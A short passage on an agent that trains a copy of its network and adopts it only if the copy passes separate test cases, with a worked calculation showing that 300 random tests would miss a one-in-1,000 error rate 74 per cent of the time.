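The agent could first train a copy of the network. As in the rule that Wang and colleagues propose, it would adopt the copy only if the copy did well on separate cases. This check might still miss rare errors. If the copy went wrong in one case in 1,000, a test on 300 random cases would find no errors 74 per cent of the time.
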